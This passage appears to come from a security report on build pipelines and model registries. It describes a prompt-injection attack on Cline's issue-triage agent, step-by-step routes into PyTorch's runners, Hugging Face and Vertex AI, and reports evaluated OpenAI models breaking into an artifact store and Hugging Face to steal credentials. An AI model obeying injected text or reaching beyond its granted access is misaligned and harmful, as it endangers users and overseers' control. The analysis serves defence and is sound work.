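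On 17 February, somebody used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The new version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their permission. Apart from that and the version number, it was identical to the previous release. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the token.

The agent was the most obvious way to get the token, but nobody has shown that the thief used it. adnanthekhan found suspicious failures in the nightly workflow between 31 January and 3 February. The failures suggested a poisoned cache but did not show who had poisoned it or how.

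The nightly workflow's tokens also had more rights than the workflow needed. It published test versions, but the extension marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to one product, so the same tokens could publish the production extension. npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline used the same package for test and production versions. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but somebody with a stolen token could bypass it.

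Publishing the nightly versions as a separate npm package, with a token that worked only for that package, would have limited the February release to people who had chosen test versions, so the harm counts as *reduced*. If the thief did come in through the agent, removing the agent's ability to run commands would have *prevented* the theft.

### What changes when an AI agent reads outsiders' text

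An ordinary pipeline step treats an outsider's text as data. A program that labels issues might search each title for the word "crash", and no title can make it install software unless the program has a bug. A language model receives its instructions and the outsider's text together and cannot reliably tell which parts to obey. Getting a model to follow instructions hidden in such text is called prompt injection. If it works, the outsider can do whatever the model's tools allow.

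Cline concluded that its arrangement was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Maintainers have learned to be careful with outsiders' pull requests because those contain code. Issues and comments need the same care once an agent that can run commands reads them. Blocking the pipeline from fetching outsiders' pull requests doesn't help if the agent can be prompted to download the code itself.

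The permissions in the workflow file also show less of what an intruder can reach. Cline's repository token was narrow, but an agent that can run commands can also use the network, the cache and any secret on the machine. Excess rights are harder to identify too, because "triage the issues" is a vaguer task than "upload this package", and a developer may add tools in case they prove useful. Cline's agent could edit files and search the web, neither of which it needed to sort bug reports.

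When adnanthekhan tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, the model, Claude Opus 4.5, installed the outsider's package in every attempt. It had no chance to inspect the package's code first, because the code ran during installation. A model that resists such instructions better would make the attack harder, but an outsider can keep opening issues. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

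1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

It is safer to assume that an outsider will sometimes control the agent's output and to limit what that output can do. An agent that sorts issues could run in a job with no command tool and choose one label from a fixed list. A second job without a model would check that the label is on the list and apply it. The outsider could then get an issue mislabelled but not run anything. Cline removed its agent workflows and said that any future automation would be read-only and unable to run commands.

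Attackers can also misuse an agent's credentials without deceiving the agent. Before LiteLLM's malicious release in October, according to Wang, an experimental platform for the company's agents held a token with full owner rights to its GitHub organisation, although the agents only needed to propose changes. The attackers extracted the token and used it to switch off the release repository's protections. A token that could only open pull requests would have prevented that.

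### Build access to model weights

None of these attacks is known to have reached a model's weights, which are usually worth far more to a developer than a signing key. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes rules for the pipelines that build and test its research infrastructure. The company restricts who can create, open or start these pipelines, mainly to protect their secrets, and who can access the machines that run them. More than one person must approve changes to the deployment branch and access to storage that holds sensitive weights. Access to that storage expires after a set time.

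These rules are fairly strict, but they might not have stopped the Axios attack even if OpenAI had applied them to its app-signing workflow. Restricting who can start a pipeline does not prevent a legitimate run from downloading a malicious package. The research environment also blocks outbound connections to addresses not on an approved list, which could have stopped malware from sending out a stolen key.

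The rules don't cover how a pipeline gets access to weights. A job that tests a new model every night can't easily ask for approval and wait for it, as a person can. If a company gives the job permanent access to avoid the delay, anyone who takes control of the job can read the weights without approval.

In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of a model's weights on a small number of monitored systems and reducing the number of people authorised to access them. For a build pipeline, this means limiting the number of machine identities with access as well as the number of people. A deployment job has to copy the weights, but a job that tests the model's answers can often send it questions without being able to read the weights.

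Shared credentials make such a count less meaningful. OpenAI disclosed that many research workloads had used the same credential to access an internal artifact store that models under evaluation took over in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger isolation for untrusted code, fewer standing privileges and the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services. It set out no specific rules for build jobs that handle weights.

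A news search found no public case of anyone stealing or altering model weights through a build pipeline. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a developer may not notice the theft, and one that does may have reasons to keep quiet.

The closest case was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's openly available models. The intruders, which turned out to be OpenAI's models under evaluation, got in through a system that processes datasets, not through a build pipeline. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that they accessed some internal datasets and stole credentials. The company verified that its container images and published packages were clean, but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models.

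## What security researchers reached in model pipelines and registries

Security researchers have several times gained enough access that they could have tampered with models or the software that runs them. Between 2023 and 2026, they got into the build system of PyTorch, a library for training and running models, and into services at Hugging Face and Google that store, convert or run other people's models. The owners have since fixed most of the flaws.

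In some of the tests, the researchers could only read a model's weights, which is enough to steal the model. In others, they could replace the weights, which can harm everyone who uses the model.

### PyTorch's persistent build machines

DevClass notes that GitHub recommends self-hosted runners only for private repositories, because they may not start clean for each job. PyTorch's repository is public, but the project attached its own machines because much of its code can be tested only on specialised hardware such as graphics processors.

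In the summer of 2023, the security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan tested PyTorch's pipeline, starting with an ordinary GitHub account. Khan had already used the same method on one of GitHub's own repositories and received $20,000 for reporting it, according to SecurityWeek. By default, GitHub required approval only for pull requests from people who had never contributed to a project. The researchers therefore corrected a typo. Once a maintainer had accepted the correction, their pull requests could start workflows without approval, and they went on as follows:

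1. They opened a draft pull request that left a remote-control program running on PyTorch's machines.
2. They waited for a more privileged job to start on one of those machines and copied its repository token, which could change code and start workflows.
3. They used the token to create a branch, altered a script there and started a workflow that ran the script. The script was in an ordinary folder, so GitHub's block on editing workflow files did not apply.
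4. The workflow held two personal access tokens, which the altered script passed to the researchers.
5. They repeated the process with another workflow and obtained AWS keys.

The personal access tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, several with administrator rights. The AWS keys allowed writing to storage that held PyTorch releases, though the researchers didn't know who downloaded from it. They also saw that they could have used one bot to propose a change to PyTorch's main branch, another to approve it and a third to merge it. PyTorch required approval from a second account, but a single workflow held the tokens of both the proposing and the approving bot, so the requirement gave little protection.

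The researchers stopped at changing the title of a GitHub release to include Stawinski's name. They did not replace any files in it or add code to the main branch. No model weights were involved, but a malicious PyTorch release could have run on the machines of developers who train models with it.

A persistent machine enlarges an intruder's access because the intruder can wait. If *k* jobs run on the machine before somebody removes the intruder, and the rights of each are *H*₁, *H*₂ and so on, the intruder's starting rights grow to

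*R*₀ = *H*₁ ∪ *H*₂ ∪ … ∪ *H*ₖ.

Suppose one job in 20 carries a token with write access and the machine runs 30 jobs a day. The chance that at least one such token passes through in a day is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79.

Halving the share of privileged jobs lowers the chance only to about 53 per cent. A project with persistent machines has to narrow access for nearly every job before it helps much.

The test job whose token the researchers copied presumably only needed to read code. A read-only token would have been enough for that job, but the researchers could have waited for another one that did need write access, so narrower tokens alone would probably have reduced the danger to PyTorch's releases without removing it. Destroying each machine after one job would have blocked this route, because the researchers' own pull request had no secrets or write access. They could still have run their code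 on PyTorch's hardware until the job ended.

### How PyTorch changed its release process

Stawinski and Khan reported their findings in August 2023 to Meta, which handled PyTorch's bug reports. Meta wrote in October that it considered the problem mitigated, and the researchers replied that it was not fully fixed. In December, Meta paid them $5,000 plus a 10 per cent bonus for the delay. Another researcher, Marcus Young, had earned $10,000 earlier that year for gaining access to a single PyTorch machine.

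PyTorch later wrote down its rules in *Document CI/CD security philosophy*. Pull requests from people outside the project now need approval before their workflows run. To keep the number of approvals manageable, PyTorch readily gives regular contributors write access to the repository. The approval rule stops an attacker from getting a typo fix merged and then running workflows without approval, but the wider write access creates more accounts worth stealing.

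PyTorch still uses some persistent machines for tests. It accepts that an intruder may be waiting on one and therefore doesn't rely on GitHub's store of repository secrets. Its release rules are stricter:

- Release builds run on single-use machines and don't use the shared cache.
- Upload jobs run in protected environments that admit only protected branches.
- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and PyTorch's stable download site never enter GitHub's secret storage, so somebody has to publish each release by hand.
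- Nobody should publish compiled files on GitHub's release pages, because anyone with write access to the repository can overwrite them.

The ban on the shared cache also blocks the kind of route that attackers later used against TanStack. The security policy for PyTorch 2.6.0 contains the same rules. They are good evidence of what PyTorch intends, but not of whether every workflow complies.

OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* goes further and advises against using a project's own machines with public repositories. For projects that do so anyway, it recommends approving every outside contributor's workflow runs and destroying the machine's environment after each job. PyTorch follows this advice for releases but only partly for tests, where it has chosen speed and better use of its hardware.

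### Hugging Face's conversion bot

Many models on Hugging Face use pickle, a file format that can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only weights, and set up a service to convert older models. Anyone could enter the name of a public model. The service loaded and converted the old file, then an official bot proposed the new file to the model's owner in a pull request.

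The service therefore ran strangers' code. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024 by the AI security firm HiddenLayer, describes how a malicious model could take over the service that was converting it. The program that ran the model's code also had the bot's token in an environment variable. HiddenLayer's researchers submitted a model to the live service and confirmed that its code could contact an outside server, but they did not take the token. They also built an imitation of the service and found that malicious code remained active there for later users. On the real service, such code could have altered every model that passed through.

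With the token, an intruder could have proposed altered weights to any repository on the site under the bot's name. The owner still had to accept the proposal, which amounts to a separate promotion step. But owners can't judge weights by reading them, and many trusted the bot. HiddenLayer gives the example of a Google image model with more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. Google had accepted only one pull request for it, which came from the bot, and had rejected one that changed the model's description. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model.

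Requiring owners to accept each proposal also doesn't protect everyone. Hugging Face tells them in the accompanying message that the demonstration on the model's page will use the converted file even if they haven't merged it. HiddenLayer warned that if a user converted a private model, an intruder in the service could steal that user's own token and read everything it gave access to.

The service needed to propose changes, but only to one repository per conversion. Hugging Face could have converted the file in a job without a token and had a separate job propose the result only to that repository. If every conversion also started on a clean machine, a malicious model could have falsified only its own conversion. Forged proposals to other owners therefore count as *prevented*.

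HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing, but Hugging Face seems not to have formally replied. By March 2026, Hugging Face had changed the converter to load only weights and refuse other code. The converter still opens pull requests with the service's token, so Hugging Face seems to have blocked the attack route without separating the token from the conversion. PyTorch's *Security Policy* describes weights-only loading as secure as far as its developers know, but notes that it has a much larger attack surface than safetensors. A flaw in the loader could expose the token again.

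The converter also checks that the new weights equal the old ones, which helps catch faulty conversions. But malicious code in the same program could disable the check, just as code in HiddenLayer's model had disabled a check on file size.

### A shared registry for customers' images

Two months later, Wiz reported a more direct route to stored artifacts at Hugging Face, whose Spaces service hosts AI applications and builds their container images from instructions that users supply. Wiz found that a running application was fairly well isolated, but the build step could reach an internal registry that also held other customers' images, and could download and overwrite all of them. Wiz does not report replacing any images.

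A build needs to save only one customer's image, so the right to overwrite other customers' images was excessive. Limiting the build's access to that customer's images would have prevented an intruder from replacing the others, though the intruder could still have put malicious code into their own application. Wiz worked with Hugging Face on the problem and recommended requiring a login even for internal registries.

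### Exposed Hugging Face tokens

An attacker can use a pipeline's published credentials without breaking into the pipeline. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how, in November 2023, Lasso Security, another AI security firm, searched public code on GitHub and Hugging Face for access tokens. The firm then queried Hugging Face's server to check whether each token still worked and what it allowed.

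The search found 1,681 valid tokens. Of these, 655 gave write access, including 77 with write access to an organisation's repositories. Those 77 mattered most because they allowed changes to Meta's Llama 2, BigScience's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, models with millions of downloads. Lanyado could also write to 14 datasets and read more than ten thousand private models.

To demonstrate write access, Lanyado created a model repository called "test" in Meta's organisation. Creating a repository doesn't by itself prove the token could overwrite an existing model, but the server had also reported the token's permissions. Lanyado does not describe changing any existing weights.

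Lanyado downloaded a private Microsoft model using a type of organisation token that Hugging Face had declared obsolete. Hugging Face's Python library blocked logins with these tokens, but its server still accepted them for reading. Lanyado got around the block by making a small change to the library on a local computer. Access rules have to be enforced on the server, because attackers can edit any software that runs on their own machines.

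Lanyado informed the owners and Hugging Face. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others revoked their tokens the same day, and Hugging Face stopped the obsolete tokens from reading models.

The benefit of narrower access depends on what the tokens were for, which Lanyado doesn't report. A script that downloads a public model needs no special rights, and one that downloads a private model needs only read access. Narrower access would have *prevented* attackers from using those scripts' tokens to replace models. A pipeline that publishes a model needs write access, but limiting its token to that model would have *reduced* the harm from a whole organisation's collection to one model.

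### Training jobs and deployed models on Vertex AI

Vertex AI is Google's platform for training and running models. The Hacker News (2024) reported in November that researchers at Unit 42 had used it to reach data and models far beyond what their starting permissions suggested. Training jobs and deployed models ran under different identities, and the researchers gained different rights from each.

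A user with permission to start a custom training job could choose what code it ran. According to Unit 42's *ModeLeak*, the job ran under a Google-managed machine identity that could, by default, read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the customer's project. Anyone allowed to start a job could therefore access all the project's stored data, and the job could have replaced any model files in those buckets. Unit 42 reports reading and exporting data but not replacing a model.

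The researchers copied other models by deploying a malicious one. It ran under a read-only identity, and their attempts to create, change or delete anything on the cluster failed, but read access was enough to copy every deployed model in the project. They also copied adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. The export button for such models was disabled in Google's web console, but the researchers could use the identity to read the underlying files directly.

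Unit 42 did all this in its own test environment, and Google fixed both problems. Unit 42 doesn't describe how the permissions changed.

A training job needs its data and a place to save its output, and a deployed model needs its own weights. With only that access, neither could have reached the project's other models, so both the possible replacement and the copying count as *prevented*. The training job could still have produced a bad version of its own model, which a separate promotion step might have caught.

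### Newer Vertex AI tests

In spring 2026, Unit 42's *Double Agents* found similar excess rights in tests of AI agents that customers build and deploy on Vertex AI. An agent's default identity could read all the storage in the customer's project. It could also download restricted container images that belonged to Google, although Google confirmed that the identity could not alter the production images. Google revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own that has fewer permissions, which protects only the customers who do so.

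Another test required no access to the victim's project. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) examined Google's Python library for uploading models to Vertex AI. If a user didn't choose a storage bucket, the library generated a bucket name from the project's ID and region. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, and the library checked only whether a bucket with that name existed, not who owned it. An attacker could therefore create the bucket first and receive the model when the victim uploaded it.

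In Hadad's test, a program automatically replaced the model about 1.4 seconds after the upload, and Google's service read the replacement a second later. When the victim deployed the model, the replacement's code ran and sent out the credentials of the serving identity. Despite whatever Google had changed in 2024, those credentials still gave read access to other deployments' weights, including a complete trained model.

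Google added a random part to the bucket's name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April. These changes block the false bucket, but Hadad reports no change to what the serving identity can read. Unit 42 saw no sign that attackers had used the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (2026).

### Single-model access, promotion and signatures

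The table compares three registry controls. It leaves out PyTorch, where the artifacts were software releases.

| Possible harm | Access to one model only | Separate promotion | Signature check before loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's bot proposes altered weights to other owners | Prevented | Already in place, but owners trusted the bot | Unaffected if the owner signs the altered file |
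| An exposed token replaces an organisation's models | Reduced to one model | Prevented for users who stay on a pinned commit | Prevented, unless the signing credential leaked too |
| A Vertex AI training job overwrites other models | Prevented | Unaffected if the job overwrites an approved version's files | Prevented, if the job can't sign for those models |
| An attacker swaps a model during upload | Unaffected, because the attacker owns the bucket | Unaffected, unless somebody notices the swap | Prevented, if the owner signed the model before uploading it |
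| A deployed model copies other models' weights | Prevented | Unaffected | Unaffected |

Promotion and signatures protect only against replacement, so only narrower read access helps against theft.

Signature checks would have helped most against the swapped upload, where narrower permissions on the victim's own storage would not have helped. But the check has to happen before any program loads the model file. In Hadad's test, the malicious code ran as soon as the serving program loaded the model, before the program examined it. On a managed platform, the customer may also depend on the provider to run the check.

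### Authorised attacks as evidence

These tests are stronger evidence that a route existed than most incident reports, because the researchers knew which credential they had used at each step, while the victim of a real attack has to reconstruct this from incomplete logs. HiddenLayer, Lasso, Wiz and Unit 42's parent company all sell security products and have an interest in alarming results. But Meta paid for the PyTorch report, and Google gave Hadad's report its top severity rating, which suggests that the systems' owners took the findings seriously.

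Responsible researchers stop before doing harm, so the last step of an attack is usually inferred. Someone who could rename a PyTorch release could very likely have replaced its files too. Estimates of how many people an attack would have affected are less certain. HiddenLayer counted more than 16 million monthly downloads of popular Google and Microsoft models whose owners had accepted the bot's changes, but that figure measures only the potential audience. Nobody has shown that any of those models was malicious.

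A handful of successful tests can't show how common such routes are. Researchers choose famous targets where they expect to find something, and they rarely publish failed attempts. Lanyado's sample was larger but included only exposed tokens. People who publish their tokens by mistake may be less careful about permissions, so the 39 per cent with write access may not hold for Hugging Face tokens in general. Estimating how common such routes are requires a broad survey, such as the scan of 10,000 machine-learning repositories in Mitiga's *Inside the AI Supply Chain* (2026).

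A test also cannot show whether an attacker had already used the same route. Stawinski and Khan used a stolen token to delete the logs of their own workflow runs, and an earlier intruder could have done the same. Young's report shows that at least one other person had gained access to a PyTorch machine that year. HiddenLayer asked whether anyone had compromised the conversion service before its own researchers did.

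A successful attack also doesn't prove that the owner's fix works, unless somebody repeats the test after the fix. Stawinski and Khan had not studied PyTorch's new arrangement closely enough to judge it. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face gives some reason for caution. Wiz warned in 2024 that code hidden in an uploaded model could obtain credentials for the cluster it ran on. Hugging Face found that the intruders collected such credentials with code hidden in a dataset.

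## Surveys of deployed workflows and experiments with tighter permissions

Researchers have collected workflow files from thousands of public GitHub repositories and checked which permissions each file sets, to find out how many ordinary pipelines hold rights they don't need. Attacks on well-known projects can't show this. The survey samples are far larger than any collection of incident reports, but workflow files reveal much more about what jobs may do to their own repository than about their access to cloud accounts and artifact stores. Finding out whether a build would still finish with fewer rights takes an experiment.

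### Write access in 2021

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) analysed 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, using data up to July 2021. It found that 99.8 per cent of the workflows could write to their repository when read access would have been enough. At that time, GitHub gave the repository token write access by default, and only about 900 of the workflows contained the field for setting permissions. Of those, 62 per cent limited the token to reading.

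So the 99.8 per cent is only the share of files without a permissions field. The researchers did not work out what each workflow needed. They reasoned that a pipeline has to read code and deliver the result, but rarely has to change the code. That is true of most test jobs, but some workflows exist to change code, for example to update a version number. The sample probably contains unusually many of these, because the researchers found repositories through the activity of GitHub's automation account and so missed those whose workflows only ran tests. Developers had also had only about three months to start using the permissions field, which GitHub introduced in April 2021.

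Still, the old default was hard to justify, because builds on GitLab, a competing platform, evidently worked without automatic write access. By default, a GitLab pipeline could only read the code it was building, and developers who wanted it to write had to set up a separate key.

The same survey suggests how common PyTorch's arrangement was. Koishybayev and colleagues found 565 public repositories that ran workflows on self-hosted machines, and in 292 of them a pull request could start such a workflow. Both figures are minimums, because developers can give their machines any label and the researchers could not recognise every one.

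### The default since 2023

The default that GitHub introduced for new organisations in February 2023 gives read access to code, packages and basic repository information, according to Palo Alto Networks. Orca Security, a cloud security company, warns that repositories created before the change probably still have write access by default. The creation date is only a rough guide, because the owner of an old repository may have tightened the setting, and a new repository normally takes its setting from its organisation, which may be much older.

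Some recent papers still describe the old default as if it applied everywhere. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) repeats the 99.8 per cent figure in the present tense. Moazen and colleagues write in one passage that the default grants write access to everything, and in another that it can include write access to most things. The second statement is accurate, because the default depends on a setting outside the workflow file.

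### Workflows that declare no permissions

Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, collected 27,863 workflow files from 7,668 active Java, Python and C++ projects and checked a random sample of 382 against ten recommended practices. In this sample, 71.2 per cent of workflows (with a margin of error of about five percentage points) declared no permissions, either for the whole workflow or for any job. The share was highest for C++ projects, at 83.3 per cent, and lowest for Java, at 63.2 per cent.

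Abrokwah and Ghaleb present this result as confirming the 99.8 per cent, but the two figures suggest a large improvement. Both mostly count workflows that don't declare permissions, and the share that do seems to have risen from 0.2 per cent in 2021 to about 29 per cent a few years later. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain the rise.

The 71.2 per cent also overstates how many workflows have write access by default. If *w* is the share of undeclared workflows whose repository still has the old default, the share of all workflows that can write for this reason is

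0.712 × *w*.

The result is about 64 per cent if *w* is 90 per cent, and about 28 per cent if *w* is 40 per cent. Abrokwah and Ghaleb did not measure *w* but assumed that every undeclared workflow could write. Outsiders can't look up a repository's setting, but GitHub prints the token's permissions near the start of each job's log, so a survey of public logs could probably measure *w*.

A declaration doesn't prove that access is narrow either. GitHub accepts `write-all` as a declaration, and a workflow that used it would pass this check.

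Some of the workflow files may not matter because nobody runs them. Khatami and colleagues looked for run records in 946 repositories that an earlier study had chosen for having them, and only 765 still had any. They also found files for workflows that developers had disabled or hardly used. Abrokwah and Ghaleb reduced this problem by requiring at least 50 runs per project, but a busy project can still contain an abandoned workflow.

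### Four scanners, four answers

Developers can check their workflows with free scanners, which read the files and report likely weaknesses. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine scanners on the same 2,722 workflows from popular repositories owned by large technology companies. Four of the scanners look for excessive permissions, and their results differed greatly.

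| Scanner | Findings | Workflows affected | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| actionlint | 24 | 24 (1%) | Invalid syntax and some broad permissions |
| poutine | 47 | 47 (2%) | Permissions in risky situations, such as when outsiders can start the workflow |
| zizmor | 2,296 | 1,046 (38%) | Permissions that look too broad, including those of single jobs |
| scorecard | 2,349 | 1,600 (59%) | Among other things, any workflow with no declaration at the top of the file |

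The scanners disagree mainly because they define the problem differently. For example, scorecard reports a workflow that has no permissions declaration at the top of the file, even though the workflow may be well configured because it declares permissions for each job. poutine ignores a test workflow with needless write access if no outsider can influence it, although a compromised action could still misuse that access.

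Fares and colleagues examined 54 of the workflows by hand to see which scanner was most accurate. They found 35 cases of excessive permissions in 31 workflows (57 per cent of the sample). They had picked the sample for variety, so this rate cannot be generalised to all workflows.

They then scored three of the scanners on permissions together with two other weaknesses, which added 17 cases. zizmor found 71 per cent of the cases, but about 40 per cent of its reports were correct. scorecard found 60 per cent, and 61 per cent of its reports were correct. poutine found 4 per cent. The fourth scanner, actionlint, missed all 35 permissions cases.

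These results fit poorly with the paper's advice. Fares and colleagues recommend poutine and actionlint as the basic set for every project, and suggest adding a scanner for unpinned actions and then one for injected commands. None of these three levels includes the two broader scanners, zizmor and scorecard, so a team that followed the advice would detect very few of its excessive permissions. The basic set may be sensible for other weaknesses, but a team concerned about its tokens should add zizmor or scorecard and accept the false alarms.

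### Why the steps of a job share one token

Even a perfect scanner could only compare a job's permissions with what the job as a whole needs. Some steps could still have more access than they need, because GitHub issues one token per job and the runner makes it available to every step. An action can get the token even if the workflow's author never passes it on, by naming it as the default value of one of its inputs. Giving a step its own, narrower token therefore doesn't limit its access, because the step can still use the job's token.

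In October 2026, Moazen and colleagues collected 500 workflows, containing 12,915 jobs, from GitHub's most popular repositories. They used a public database to look up the permissions each job's actions need, and counted a job as over-privileged if at least one step would hold a permission that only another step needed. By this test, 5,986 jobs, or 46.3 per cent, were over-privileged.

The definition is much stricter than the one used in the other surveys. A job can fail to meet it even if its author has granted exactly the permissions the job needs, as in the style-checking job described earlier. About 97 per cent of the jobs that had several steps with known permissions did not meet it. This result reflects badly on GitHub's permission system more than on the developers who use it.

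The estimate could be too low because the researchers left out the many actions that had no entry in the database, and so missed some over-privileged jobs. It could also be too high because much of the excess access is harmless. When the researchers ran 39 of the jobs and recorded what each step did, they found that 38 were over-privileged, but only 14 were once they ignored permission to read public data. In a private repository, the same read access could expose confidential code.

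The sample is also unusual because it averages almost 26 jobs per workflow, whereas Abrokwah and Ghaleb found that most workflows have only one job. A few very large workflows may account for many of the 12,915 jobs, so the 46.3 per cent figure probably shouldn't be applied to GitHub as a whole.

### How Granite withholds the token

The researchers' system, Granite, gives each step its own permissions without requiring changes to the workflow. It consists of a modified version of GitHub's runner and a separate program, the controller, which holds the real token in a container that the steps can't reach. A job runs as follows:

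1. The runner receives the job from GitHub and passes the repository token to the controller.
2. Before each step, the controller creates a random identifier for that step. The runner puts the identifier wherever the step would normally find the token.
3. When the step contacts GitHub, its request goes through the controller, which uses the identifier to recognise the step.
4. The controller works out which permission the request requires and checks it against the list approved for that step.
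5. If the step has the permission, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards the request. Otherwise it returns an error.
6. When the step ends, the controller cancels the identifier and the runner stops any programs the step left behind.

A malicious step can try to bypass the controller by contacting GitHub directly, but GitHub rejects the request because it doesn't recognise the identifier. Granite also prevents steps from reading the runner's memory, where the tj-actions attackers found their victims' secrets.

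In the style-checking job, an intruder who takes over tj-actions/changed-files, the action that lists changed files, can normally use the job's token to approve a malicious pull request. Granite's controller blocks the approval because it requires write access and this step has only read access. The step that posts the findings can still post them.

The permissions Granite allows also depend on the event that started the workflow. The changed-files action needs no permissions after an ordinary commit, so Granite gives it none. A fixed list for each action would grant the same permissions for every event.

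### Attacks and blocked requests

To test Granite, Moazen and colleagues ran workflows from 20 popular repositories and confirmed 42 over-privileged jobs. They chose ten of these jobs, from eight repositories, and wrote an attack for each. In private copies of the projects, they replaced one action with a malicious version that misused the job's token. One attack approved and merged a pull request in the graphics library three.js, another dismissed security alerts in Node.js, and a third added a backdoor to Axios.

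All ten attacks worked on GitHub's ordinary runner, and Granite blocked all ten. Seven of them also tried to get around Granite, for instance by reusing an identifier that an earlier step had left on the disk. This is good evidence that the design works as the researchers intended, but they wrote both the defence and the attacks, and somebody else might think of a method they didn't.

Granite also removed write access from about 83.3 per cent of the steps that had it. On average, six steps in a job could write and only one needed to. The per-job results add up to 235 steps with write access under GitHub's system and 40 under Granite. The benefit varied a lot between jobs. In one ten-step job, no step needed to write, while in each of two two-step jobs, one step did.

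Moazen and colleagues acknowledge that a step that no longer has write access may still be able to cause a harmful change. Because the steps share files, a malicious step can alter the source code and wait for a later step with legitimate write access to commit it.

### Do the builds still work?

The researchers tested Granite's compatibility with 48 jobs that used 127 different actions. Eight of the jobs failed with or without Granite, mostly because something they depended on had changed or disappeared. Of the 40 that worked on the ordinary runner, 39 also worked with Granite. The exception needed direct control of the machine's container software, which Granite blocks because a step could use it to reach the controller.

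However, Granite ran in observation mode in this test, so it recorded which permissions each step used and refused nothing. The test showed that routing requests through the controller rarely breaks a build, but it didn't measure how often builds would break once Granite started refusing requests.

The main danger is that Granite will miss a permission that a step needs only occasionally. Suppose an action opens a pull request only when it finds an outdated file, and it finds none while Granite is observing. The approved list will then lack permission to open pull requests, and the job will fail the first time the action tries to open one. Granite logs the refusal, so the developer can correct the list, though perhaps in the middle of an urgent release. The researchers reduced this risk by triggering every event and condition they could identify in each workflow, but this took manual work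 that a busy team might skip.

The alternative is to work out permissions from an action's code without running it, but this can also break builds. In 3 of the 46 cases it covered, one such tool, COSSETER, missed a permission that Granite had recorded a step using. In two of them, the action started another program to push a commit, and COSSETER did not identify this as a request to GitHub. The database behind the 46.3 per cent figure matched Granite's observations in only 105 of 123 cases.

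### The cost of step-level permissions

Steps took 7.9 per cent longer on average when Granite enforced its rules. Observation mode added 16.5 per cent, but a team needs it only while preparing or updating the rules. Most of the delay came from sending requests through an extra program. These measurements come from a test workflow of 12 jobs on one machine, and the delay might be larger or smaller for other jobs.

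Upkeep may be a bigger burden than the delay. Granite identifies a step partly by its position in the job, so adding a step near the beginning requires observing the job again. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 49,000 repositories, reports that developers change 7.3 per cent of workflow files each week. At that rate, a company with 200 workflows would change about 15 files a week. Many changes would not affect the order of steps, but somebody would have to check.

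Granite also requires a project to run its own machines, because outsiders can't modify GitHub's hosted runners. GitHub advises against using self-hosted runners for public repositories, and PyTorch's experience shows why. Granite assumes that each runner handles only one job, which avoids the worst of PyTorch's problem, but the project has to ensure this itself. A small project that uses GitHub's hosted runners might do better to split its jobs.

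GitHub could avoid this trade-off by building step-level permissions into its own service. Moazen and colleagues report that when they presented their work to GitHub, the company acknowledged the benefits, but that it is currently focusing on making actions immutable, which does not limit what an action can do once it runs.

### What the surveys count and what intruders take

Granite controls only the repository token. Moazen and colleagues exclude stored secrets, personal access tokens and job identity tokens. The other surveys also focus on the repository token when they measure permissions, although many of the worst losses in real attacks involved other credentials. HashiCorp's exposed signing key, LiteLLM's publishing credentials and the European Commission's AWS key were all separate from the repository token. The TanStack attackers published their packages with a job identity token.

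Two of the workflows that intruders exploited would have passed Abrokwah and Ghaleb's permissions check. TanStack's release workflow had to declare its permissions because GitHub issues job identity tokens only to workflows that request them. Cline's maintainers had limited their AI agent's repository token to reading code and writing to issues.

Most of the secrets leaked in the tj-actions attack were repository tokens, so the repository token is still worth protecting. But a survey that counts only that token's permissions misses some of the longer-lived credentials that do the most damage.

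Koishybayev and colleagues came closer to measuring what intruders steal. Almost half of the repositories they surveyed passed at least one secret to a workflow. Developers had given secrets directly to about 4,500 third-party actions. About 5,700 actions could read secrets that nobody had given them, because they ran in the same job as a step that used one. GitHub had verified the creators of only 53 of those 5,700. GitHub told the researchers that it allowed this access intentionally but planned to restrict it. In March 2025, the tj-actions attackers could still collect all of a job's secrets from the runner.

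Even this count doesn't show how much damage a theft could do. One secret might only let a thief post messages to a chat room, while another might let them publish a package that millions of people install. The workflow file seldom shows the difference, because it contains a secret's name but not the rights it grants.

### Rights in artifact stores and model registries

None of these studies measures how much unneeded access pipelines have to artifact stores in general. The closest evidence is a comparison of Granite with a tool from GitHub's security researchers that monitors a job as it runs and then recommends permissions for it. In two of the 30 jobs that both tools examined, a step uploaded a container image to GitHub's registry. GitHub's tool missed both uploads because it didn't monitor traffic to the registry. A developer who followed its recommendation would have removed the permission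 to upload and broken the job.

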